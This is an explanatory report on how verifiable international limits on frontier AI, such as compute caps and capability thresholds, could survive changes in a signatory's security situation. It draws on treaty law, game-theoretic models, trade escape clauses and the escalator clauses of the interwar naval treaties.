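# Designing verifiable limits on AI development that survive changes in a party's security situation

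## What is an AI capability limit, and what changes in security could upset it?

An AI capability limit is an agreed ceiling on how advanced an AI system may be, or on an input used as a proxy for how advanced it is. States might want one because they fear losing control of the systems their own developers build, or fear what a rival could do with such a system. A state that holds back alone risks falling behind. No binding international limit on frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day) appears in the public record as of early December 2026. Analysts therefore draw on older arms treaties, drafts, models, and the general law of treaties to assess how one would hold up.

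Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI system with more than a fixed amount of computation. Two years later, a country that never signed (a non-party) starts to build a very large data centre, and it has already bought enough chips to train a system at the limit. Neither signatory has cheated, but both are less secure than when they signed, and each has to decide whether to keep observing the limit.

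Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a very similar situation, with the NATO states and China as signatories. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and that the fastest buildout of a frontier facility so far took around four months. So the signatories might have a year, or much less, before the outsider could start training on roughly equal terms. Finke assumes that they can neither prevent the build-up nor reliably predict it, which may be too pessimistic if states learn to track large concentrations of chips.

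### Limiting capability, or limiting compute

In training, a developer adjusts an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs well. One such process from start to finish is a training run, and the amount of calculation it uses is its compute. Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute cap is a capability limit that sets the maximum FLOP anyone may use to train one system.

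A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand such chips, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would need 29 days. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore affect only the few organisations with very large data centres. This is much of its appeal, because chips and power lines are physical and an inspector can in principle count them before the system exists.

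But compute is only a proxy for capability. Finke points out that a compute cap does not pause AI development, because better training data and algorithms keep increasing the capability that a given amount of compute yields. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year, then after three years a training run at the cap produces a model that would have needed eight times the cap when the parties signed. A party could then comply with the cap while training a model that the cap was meant to prevent.

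The alternative is to limit capability itself. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies should agree on how far their systems may surpass human abilities, with safeguards to match each threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested perplexity as one measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and better models score lower. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that followed. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8.

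A threshold of this kind would catch an algorithmic advance that a compute cap misses. However, two laboratories can compare perplexities only if they test on the same text, split into tokens in the same way, and skill at predicting text is at best loosely related to skill at, say, breaking into computer networks. A developer can watch perplexity fall during a training run and stop in time, but an outsider cannot measure it by counting chips. The other side would need access to the model or would have to trust the developer's report. OpenAI addressed its proposal to companies, and the need for access is a much greater burden between states that suspect each other.

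Both kinds of limit can be designed to change. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for an agreed condition that raises the cap once the parties meet it, and imagines a series of gradual increases. OpenAI's limits would loosen as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. These conditions depend on whether advanced AI has become safer to build, so they don't help a state that has become less secure for another reason, such as a new rival.

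### Changes that can upset a limit

A state's security situation, as used here, consists of the threats it faces and its means of meeting them, as the state itself judges them. The definition uses the state's own judgment because a government that wrongly believes it is in danger may abandon a limit as readily as one that is right.

The non-party's build-up in the opening case is harder to interpret in practice, because a data centre's location does not show who uses it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless the company has its headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Under a compute cap, a large new facility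 in a third country could be that country's own attempt to reach the frontier or a signatory's attempt to evade the limit, and outsiders may be unable to tell which for quite a while.

This can lead one signatory to suspect that another is preparing a breakout, even if no one is cheating. A breakout is a rapid advance past the limit, secret or open, meant to gain a lead before others can respond. How long the worried side can safely wait depends partly on the catch-up time, which is how long a secretly advancing follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level of capability. It also depends on the response window, which is how long a complying party has to detect and answer a breakout before it is too late. Finke estimates that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is roughly right, the worried side has little time to wait.

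A technical advance can upset a limit without any hostile act. It can change what the limit means, as in the halving example. It can also add to the overhang, the unused capacity that builds up under a limit and that a state could use at once if the limit ended, such as idle chips or well-known training methods that the limit prohibits. A permitted system may also turn out to be more dangerous than anyone expected when the limit was set. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* mentions models that identify weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. A government that learns others may be able to read its secure communications has a new security problem, whether or not the model involved complied with the limit.

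War or the loss of an ally changes the value of AI to a state more abruptly. A country that relied on a partner's protection or AI systems may decide it needs its own. In wartime, AI is attractive partly because of its speed. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's army has sought to use AI to make military decisions faster than its adversaries can. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) A limit that both sides tolerated in peacetime could look reckless to commanders who expect to lose if they decide more slowly than the enemy.

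Lastly, a new government may hold different beliefs about the risk even if nothing has changed outside the country. The range of opinion within the United States shows how far policy could swing. President Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill on the subject. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and set up a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Either view could guide US policy within the life of a treaty. Finke expects a signatory's assessment of AI to change faster than its assessments in other policy areas, and sees this as a reason to leave states a plausible way out.

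### The routes open to a state, and the default rules

A state that no longer finds the limit acceptable has several courses:

- It can use an escalator clause, if the agreement has one. Such a clause lets a party exceed the limit by a notified amount when a stated threat appears, while the agreement stays in force.
- It can suspend some or all of its obligations without leaving. This is potentially a much wider release than an escalator clause, since nothing need cap what the state does in the meantime.
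- It can withdraw. A withdrawal right usually comes with a notice period, the time between announcing the withdrawal and being free of the obligations. Under a supreme-interests clause, the party must also declare that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.
- It can ask the others to renegotiate, which works only if they agree.
- It can breach the agreement, openly or in secret.

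When an agreement doesn't cover an issue, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules (FCDO, 1980). The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. This matters less than it might, because the International Court of Justice has held that Articles 60 to 62 in many respects state customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the Convention.

Article 54 allows a party to leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit provision, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties evidently intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. In the opening case, on the fastest building schedule to date, the non-party's data centre could have been running for eight months before a signatory that gave notice on the first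 day of construction was free to respond. Finke recommends writing a four-month notice period into the treaty for roughly this reason.

Article 60 covers material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other can terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others can terminate or suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects can suspend it between itself and the offender. Any innocent party can also suspend its own obligations altogether if the treaty is one where a party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". A compute cap seems likely to fit that description, since each party's restraint makes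 sense only while the others hold back too.

While a treaty is suspended, Article 72 requires the parties to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its resumption. A state that trained a far more capable AI system during a suspension would have trouble arguing that it had met this condition, because it could hardly give up the knowledge it gained from the training run.

The Convention's procedures slow all of this down. Under Article 65, a state that relies on one of the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another state objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one within twelve months, either side can start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General. Under Article 68, a state can revoke its notification at any time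 before it takes effect, so a temporary scare need not end the treaty. Article 73 expressly leaves open how an outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty.

### Why a change of circumstances rarely releases a state

Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, seems to fit the opening case, but its conditions are strict. Finke thinks a non-party with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would be a likely way to satisfy it. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent. The change must also radically transform the extent of the remaining obligations, and it must not result from a breach by the state invoking the article.

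The leading test was a dispute over a joint system of locks and power stations that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty at an end, arguing among other things that circumstances had changed because communism had fallen, the project had become less profitable and environmental knowledge had advanced. The International Court of Justice rejected this plea in 1997. It found that political conditions were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose and that the environmental developments were not completely unforeseen. The treaty also contained articles "designed to accommodate change", which the parties could have used to deal with those developments. The court added that such a plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

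With a compute cap, a signatory could probably show that its lead over outsiders was an essential basis of its consent, and the negotiators could say so in the preamble. But the more clearly they wrote it down, the harder it would be to claim later that nobody had foreseen the lead's disappearance. Finke's scenario has the same weakness, because a risk that researchers discuss in print before anyone signs is hard to describe as unforeseen. An escalator clause would also count against the plea, because it is designed to accommodate change.

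The requirement about obligations may be harder still to meet. After the non-party builds its data centre, a signatory has the same duty as before, to stay under the cap. Complying has become more dangerous, but the *extent* of the duty probably has not changed. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT)*, a short note by an energy treaty's own organisation, puts the condition more loosely, as a change that makes further implementation "unduly burdensome". A threatened state would much prefer that reading to the court's own wording, which supports its case less. The Danube judgment gives very little support to a new government that only worries less about AI.

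The same judgment bears on suspected cheating. Hungary also argued that Czechoslovakia had breached the treaty by building a diversion of the river on Czechoslovak territory. The court found that the construction was lawful and that the breach came only in October 1992, when Czechoslovakia diverted the water. Hungary had therefore acted too early. Similarly, if a treaty caps training runs but does not restrict construction, a party that watches its partner build an enormous data centre may have no breach to invoke until the forbidden run begins, and by then much of its time to respond may be gone. A plea of necessity would not end the treaty either. It can excuse non-performance during an emergency, but the duty resumes when the emergency ends.

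So the default rules give little relief to a state whose security worsens while everyone complies. If the parties want to be able to respond to such a change, they have to write that into the agreement.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Governments had not come near that stage. In late September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026". On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors, which the Associated Press described as voluntary. The accord places no obligation on any other state.

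US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met there on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. It remains unclear whether the dialogue itself held the exchange due by November.

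The most specific result concerned the use of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both countries fully kept this promise, they could still train systems of any size.

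Calls to go slower came mostly from outside government. Axios' *First look* describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. On 30 November, the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic said it would delay the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) summarises an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only legislation could secure general compliance. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors by pausing in September, and gave this as a reason for common standards.

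## Why would a state abandon a limit it once wanted, and does a lawful way out help?

Two rivals can both prefer a limit on AI to a race and still each have a reason to break it. Game theorists model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose separately and neither can bind the other. Suppose that every year states A and B each either hold back or advance past the limit, with the payoffs below, A's first. The numbers are illustrative, and for now only their order matters.

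| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A advances | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by advancing. A does better by advancing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Neither has to be aggressive or misinformed for this to happen. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, bases an economic model of an AI pause on the same tension, in which both countries gain from the pause but each has an incentive to advance in secret.

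The order of the payoffs is open to dispute, though. A government that expects an advanced system to escape its developers' control might value a lone advance at 2 instead of 4. It would then hold back as long as it felt sure the other side was doing the same. Because it would advance only out of fear, it would need reassurance more than the threat of punishment.

Even with the original numbers, repetition can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose A values next year's payoff at 80 per cent of this year's, the following year's at 64 per cent, and so on, and suppose B will respond to any breach by advancing permanently. If A breaks the limit, it gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Those later losses are worth 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 8 today, so A keeps to the limit. This holds only if B finds out about a breach and next year's payoffs are roughly the same as this year's.

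### When one side expects to grow stronger

The payoffs of an agreement change when the states in it grow stronger at different rates. A commitment problem arises when a state can't bind itself to keep a promise that it will later have the power and the motive to break. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon used this idea to help explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell worked out how large a shift in power must be to break a bargain.

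Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide a territory's income every year. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the income and give the rest to the winner. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent of the original income. Next year the rising state's chance of winning will go from 40 to 70 per cent. It could then get 56 per cent by fighting, so it will accept no less, which leaves the declining state with 44 per cent. The declining state therefore does better to fight now. If the rising state's chance went only to 60 per cent, it could demand 48 per cent. The declining state would keep 52 per cent, so it would wait.

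In Powell's model, patient states fight when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the share that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, they fight when the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. Powell lets the declining state take everything in the year before the shift, but even that is too little compensation if the states are patient. The rising state would gladly promise restraint, because war would hurt it too, but both sides know that the guarantee "would be worthless" once that state is dominant, according to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* from Political Violence at a Glance.

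Powell found the same mechanism in three situations that Fearon had treated separately. Power may shift because one economy grows faster, or because a state that keeps negotiating gives up the advantage of striking first. It may also shift because the states are bargaining over a source of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967, so each concession weakens the state that makes it.

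The model is about war, though Powell finds the same logic in coups and civil wars. Under an AI limit, the nearest equivalent to attacking early is leaving early to get ahead while a lead is still useful. If the rival is buying chips faster, a signatory can foresee a date after which the rival could break out of the limit more quickly than the signatory could. After that date, only goodwill will hold the rival to its promise not to break out.

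Better inspection would not remove this problem. In Powell's model, both states know everything relevant about each other, and the bargain fails anyway. His historical example is Britain in 1939, when the government became more certain about its adversary after Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and what it learned made war more likely.

Slowing the shift could make it less dangerous. In Fearon's model of bargaining over sources of power, the states never fight as long as a small concession changes the balance only slightly. They may fight when a small concession produces a jump, as when one side gains a mountain pass. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed share *d* of the prize, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) for war to occur, which is again 25 points when a fifth is lost. By analogy, a compute cap that rises in many small steps should be less dangerous than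 one that rises in a few large ones, unless a small step carries a system past some militarily decisive ability. Nobody can say with much confidence where such points lie.

### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In the repeated game, B must also be able to notice a breach. Inspections are the obvious way to detect one, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse them because they reveal more than compliance. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, so an agreement to spend less should be attractive, yet they rarely make one. Fear of secret cheating is the common explanation, but Coe and Vaynman consider it incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

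In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, which they call the transparency requirement. To meet the security requirement, it also has to reveal little enough that the monitoring state would not rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or arming itself.

The transparency requirement becomes much harder to meet as a secret programme becomes faster. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 10 to the state under inspection, that a successful secret programme would be worth 40, and that starting one costs nothing. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a given period, its expected gain is 4. The state loses the deal if the programme succeeds or if inspectors notice it first. If they notice a share *τ* of programmes that have not yet succeeded, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9*τ*) × 10, so deterrence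 requires *τ* to be at least one third. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, *τ* has to be at least three quarters.

Suppose that any access good enough to catch more than half of such programmes would also show the inspecting state how to cripple the other's forces. A deal is then possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. This is why a state might abandon a limit it once wanted. If better algorithms let a rival reach a dangerous capability sooner, inspections that were adequate at signing no longer are, and stronger ones may expose more than the inspected state will accept.

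Coe and Vaynman's starkest evidence comes from Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was meanwhile helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

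Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in yards where spies could watch. They never agreed to limit aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be turned to military use and only inspectors could have checked for this. Britain resisted inspection partly because it feared exposing how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British guarantee, would have been among those to find out.

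The Cold War cases are more informative because they come in pairs. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missiles from above. In the early 1980s, American negotiators working on intermediate-range missiles proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept them either. The later treaty allowed inspectors at one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

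The explanation is plausible because the two rivals in each pair were the same and the means of monitoring had changed. It is not conclusive, because the Soviet leadership had also changed between the two rounds of missile talks. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in all their settings make up almost 40 per cent of global arming over two centuries, but that figure reflects the size of their chosen cases, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. The theory is also better at explaining why states sign than why they leave. Coe and Vaynman themselves attribute the end of the naval limits to political change in Germany and Japan. Their main model lets only one side arm, though according to their online appendix the main results hold when both can.

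The theory gives mixed predictions for AI. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which happens slowly in a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a small team could do quickly at any of many military bases. Very large training runs are more like the plants, while research on better algorithms is more like the weapons work. But a data centre may also hold commercial secrets and military projects, and a government that hides much of its economy has more to fear from inspectors. Gan counts the resources used for monitoring but not this security risk, so an AI agreement would probably burden its parties more than it does in that model.

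### What an escape clause can do

Some pressures to abandon a limit are temporary, and an agreement that ends at the first of them loses the years of restraint that could have followed. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) studied this problem for tariffs in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Their escape clause lets a state suspend a concession without violating or ending the agreement. They argue that such a clause sustains cooperation only if a state must give something up to use it.

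In the payoff table from the start of this section, A gains 1 in an ordinary year by advancing while B holds back. An occasional alarm, such as a non-party's new data centre, raises that year's gain to 10, which is more than the 8 that A would lose later. A then breaks the limit, B retaliates, and the restraint ends permanently, even if the alarm passes within months.

Suppose instead that the treaty lets A exceed the limit for one year if it openly pays a cost *k*, and that B agrees not to retaliate.

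| Cost *k* | In an ordinary year | In an alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A pays 0.5 to gain 1 | A pays 0.5 to gain 10 | Both sides use the clause every year |
| 5 | A holds back | A pays 5 to gain 10, then returns | The limit survives the alarm |
| 9 | A holds back | A leaves, because 9 is more than the 8 it would save | The limit collapses |

With *k* at 0.5, both sides advance every year and lose *k* each time, which leaves each with 0.5 a year, compared with 1 a year under no treaty. Setting *k* at 9 is no better than having no clause. Any *k* between 1 and 8 deters routine use of the clause and still keeps an alarmed state inside the agreement.

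The upper figure of 8 leaves out future alarms. It falls to about 7.5 if each side independently has a one-in-ten chance of an alarm each year and an alarm adds nothing once both are racing. On the same assumptions, the agreement with a cost of 5 is worth about 15.6 to each side over the long run, compared with about 12.4 for an agreement that collapses at the first alarm and 5 for racing from the start.

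A state makes the payment because it would lose the agreement if it refused, so no court or police force has to collect it. An international body only has to confirm to the other parties that the state has paid. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study the harder case in which each government has private information about the pressure it is under. A state reporting a threat from secret intelligence is in a similar position. If its partners can't check the claim, a substantial payment at least discourages the state from inventing a threat.

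Trade practice fits part of the theory. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face their retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less burdensome anti-dumping rules, which allow duties on goods sold below fair value, more than two thousand times from 1970 on. When GATT's members revised the rules in the Uruguay Round, they suspended the right to retaliate for the first three years to draw governments back to the main clause. So governments respond to the burden attached to an escape clause, and negotiators adjust that burden deliberately. These counts don't show whether the clause made the trade system last longer.

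An alternative is to allow retaliation but limit how long it lasts. Rosendorff and Milner credit George Downs and David Rocke (1995) with a model in which states punish a breach for a few periods and then cooperate again. In that model, uncertainty about domestic politics leads states to choose shorter punishments, which reduces cooperation. This seems a poor fit for AI, because both sides would be advancing during even a short punishment and might be unable to undo what they had built.

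*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, among others, for the idea that a right to leave makes a state more willing to join, because it insures the state against other members leaving or conditions changing. A long notice period protects the remaining members from a sudden exit, but it also delays a state with a genuine reason to leave, as the Vienna Convention's twelve-month default would.

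A lawful way out can also make a treaty easier to negotiate. Fearon argues that when states expect an agreement to last, they bargain harder over its terms because they will have to live with them for longer. Rosendorff and Milner think that an escape clause eases this, since no state is then permanently bound to a bad bargain. *Flexibility in International Agreements* mentions the related risk that treaties drift towards terms that suit the most risk-averse participant. In an AI treaty, that could mean a cap too high to restrain anyone.

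### What treaties contain, and what the counts can prove

The best data on withdrawal and escape clauses come from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016), which draws on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Seventy per cent have a withdrawal provision and 19 per cent have an escape clause. Most of the agreements also have a finite duration, including just over half of the environmental ones and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. Only 13 of the 234, around 6 per cent, have no withdrawal provision, escape clause or time limit.

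Treaties normally include some way out, so a permanent AI limit with no exit would be very unusual. An escalator clause would be less common than a withdrawal right, but not especially unusual. Notice periods vary considerably. The four months that Finke suggests is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so most of the others give longer notice.

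States also seem to choose these terms with some care. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tests predictions from a formal model on a random sample of agreements. States use finite durations more often when the future is more uncertain and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when such durations are burdensome. The 2016 book likewise treats the presence of an escape clause as something to be explained by the kind of problem the parties faced and how uncertain they were.

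This is good evidence about why states write such clauses. It is weak evidence that the clauses keep treaties alive, because the states that choose them tend to be the ones expecting trouble. Imagine 100 treaties, half in a calm field and half in a turbulent one, where the negotiators add escape clauses mostly in the turbulent field:

| | With a clause: survived | Without a clause: survived |
|---|---|---|
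| Calm field | 9 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| Turbulent field | 20 of 40 | 4 of 10 |
| All treaties | 29 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

Here the clause raises survival by ten percentage points in both fields, but across all 100 treaties, 58 per cent of those with a clause survive and 72 per cent of those without one do. Someone who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that escape clauses make treaties less likely to survive. Totals can also make clauses look more helpful than they are, if states that already trust each other are more willing to grant exits. And no sample of treaties can include the agreements that states never signed because they could not agree on an exit.

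A convincing test of whether escape clauses prolong a limit would need clauses that changed for reasons unrelated to the danger the treaty faced, or at least a close comparison of the same states before and after a change. Rosendorff and Milner say that a proper test of their own claim about uncertainty is beyond the scope of their article. For security agreements, the support for escape clauses is mostly theoretical, so the claim that they prolong a limit is tentative.

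### How far the trade results carry over to security

Rosendorff and Milner observed that arms-control agreements have often lacked escape clauses, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements and the treaties on intermediate-range missiles. Some of these allow withdrawal after notice and some have a time limit, but none seems to permit a temporary departure. Their explanation is that arms control faces fewer sudden domestic pressures than trade does, because the public and interest groups are less involved and the military can help shape the terms.

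This may be right for the Cold War, but it would be a weak basis for AI policy, where large companies, investors and voters all have a stake. A simpler explanation is also possible: a temporary departure from an arms limit may have permanent results. By contrast, a government can remove a tariff after a year and compensate the exporters who lost sales. The model depends on departures being reversible, since a state that uses the clause returns to the same game in the next period.

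The calculation changes if one use of the escape clause gives A a lead that B can never close. A stands to lose 8 by breaking the limit only because B can respond by advancing, which cuts A's payoff from 3 to 1. Suppose instead that a year's head start lets A keep getting 4 every year whatever B does. A then loses nothing by leaving and would give up nothing to stay, so the middle row of the escape-clause table disappears. Knowing this, B would be foolish to tolerate even the first use.

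How bad this is depends on what the clause allows. If a state may build extra data-centre capacity but not train with it, the parties can switch the capacity off afterwards, and the comparison with tariffs is reasonable. A larger training run is harder to reverse, because the state keeps the knowledge it gained, as it would after a suspension, and nobody could easily verify that it had deleted every copy of the model.

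The effect of using the escape clause also depends on who caused the alarm. Rosendorff and Milner assume for simplicity that shocks hit the two countries independently, and they say that correlated shocks would not change their central result. If a non-party's build-up alarmed both signatories at once, they could raise the limit together without either gaining on the other. But if A is alarmed by B, A's use of the clause will alarm B in turn. B then has the same reason to use it, and A will see B's response as confirmation that it was right to worry.

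## How did escalator clauses work in the naval treaties between the world wars?

Two of the three naval treaties that the great powers concluded between 1922 and 1936 had escalator clauses, which let a party temporarily exceed a limit without leaving the treaty. Arms-control treaties have seldom allowed this, and these clauses are probably the closest precedents for an escalator clause in an AI agreement. Governments invoked the naval clauses in 1936 and 1938, and many of the telegrams in which officials argued over them are now public.

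### What the treaties limited

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty in February 1922. It dealt mainly with capital ships, essentially battleships, which it defined as warships other than aircraft carriers that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns with a calibre (barrel width) of more than 8 inches. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States series, sets two kinds of limit. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The limit on a single ship resembles a compute cap on one training run, while the cap on a navy's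 total tonnage is more like a limit on how many chips a country may own.

Smaller warships had a maximum size but no national total, so the powers could still compete in cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The London treaty of 1930 set totals for three of the five powers. Part III of the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* allows the United States and the British Commonwealth 150,000 tons of destroyers each and Japan 105,500, with 52,700 tons of submarines for each of the three. The navies had to be within these totals on 31 December 1936. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not join Part III.

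Only the United States, Britain and France signed the Second London treaty in March 1936, and it set no limits on national totals. It kept the 35,000-ton maximum for a capital ship, reduced the largest gun to 14 inches and held new cruisers to 8,000 tons. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* also required each party to announce its building programme every year, then send the others the details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel, the first step in construction.

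Tonnage was a useful measure because guns, armour and engines all add weight, so a designer who wanted more of one had to accept less of another. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an essay on a naval-history blog, explains that Britain pushed for 14-inch guns because it doubted that a balanced ship with 16-inch guns could reach modern speeds on 35,000 tons. Calibre also mattered separately from tonnage because a shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its width, making a 16-inch shell about 50% heavier than a 14-inch one.

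A rival could also roughly estimate tonnage from outside, because a floating ship weighs as much as the water it displaces. For example, a hull might be 700 feet long and 106 feet wide, sit 29 feet deep, and fill 57 per cent of a box with those dimensions. It would displace about 1.23 million cubic feet of water. Since 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh a ton, the ship would weigh about 35,000 tons. The treaties required governments to report length, width and depth in the water for this kind of comparison. Depth is the weak point, because one more foot adds over 1,000 tons and a ship sits lower when it carries fuel, which the treaties excluded from the official tonnage.

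That margin left room to cheat, and Naval Gazing says that Japan, Italy and Germany did so extensively. Its example is a "10,000-ton" ship that really weighed about 12,000 tons. It argues that the limits were still worth having, because without them the ship might have weighed 20,000 tons and carried 10-inch guns.

### What each clause allowed

The Washington treaty had no escalator clause, but it provided for a conference, suspension in wartime and a right to terminate. The two London treaties added ways to exceed particular limits.

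| Clause | Trigger | Who judges it | Notice | Permitted departure | Rights of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, Article XXI | Any change of circumstances that materially affects a party's naval security | That party | It requests a conference | None, unless all agree to amend the treaty | Each can block an amendment |
| Washington, Article XXII | A war that affects a party's naval defence | The party at war | Notice, with no waiting period | Nearly all obligations, until the war ends | They consult, and each may suspend if they can't agree |
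| Washington, Article XXIII | None needed | Not applicable | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | The whole treaty | The treaty ends for everyone, and all meet within a year of the notice |
| London 1930, Article 21 | New construction by a power outside Part III that affects a party's security | That party | Notice with figures and reasons, but no waiting period | Whatever increase in tonnage the party specifies | A proportionate increase in the same category |
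| Second London, Article 6(2) | Cruiser construction by any power, including another party | The party that feels threatened | Notice with reasons, then the usual four months before laying a keel | Cruisers of up to 10,000 tons | The same right |
| Second London, Article 24 | A war that affects a party's naval defence | The party at war | Prompt notice of what it is suspending | Any or all obligations | They consult, and each may suspend if they can't agree |
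| Second London, Article 25 | A non-party authorises, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | No named judge of the fact; each party judges what its security needs | Notice with reasons, then three months | Whatever the party considers necessary, until the treaty expires | Each may depart from the limits after the three months |
| Second London, Article 26 | Any other change of circumstances that affects a party's security | That party | Notice with reasons, then three months | That year's building programme, but not the limits on size and guns | Each may change its own programme |

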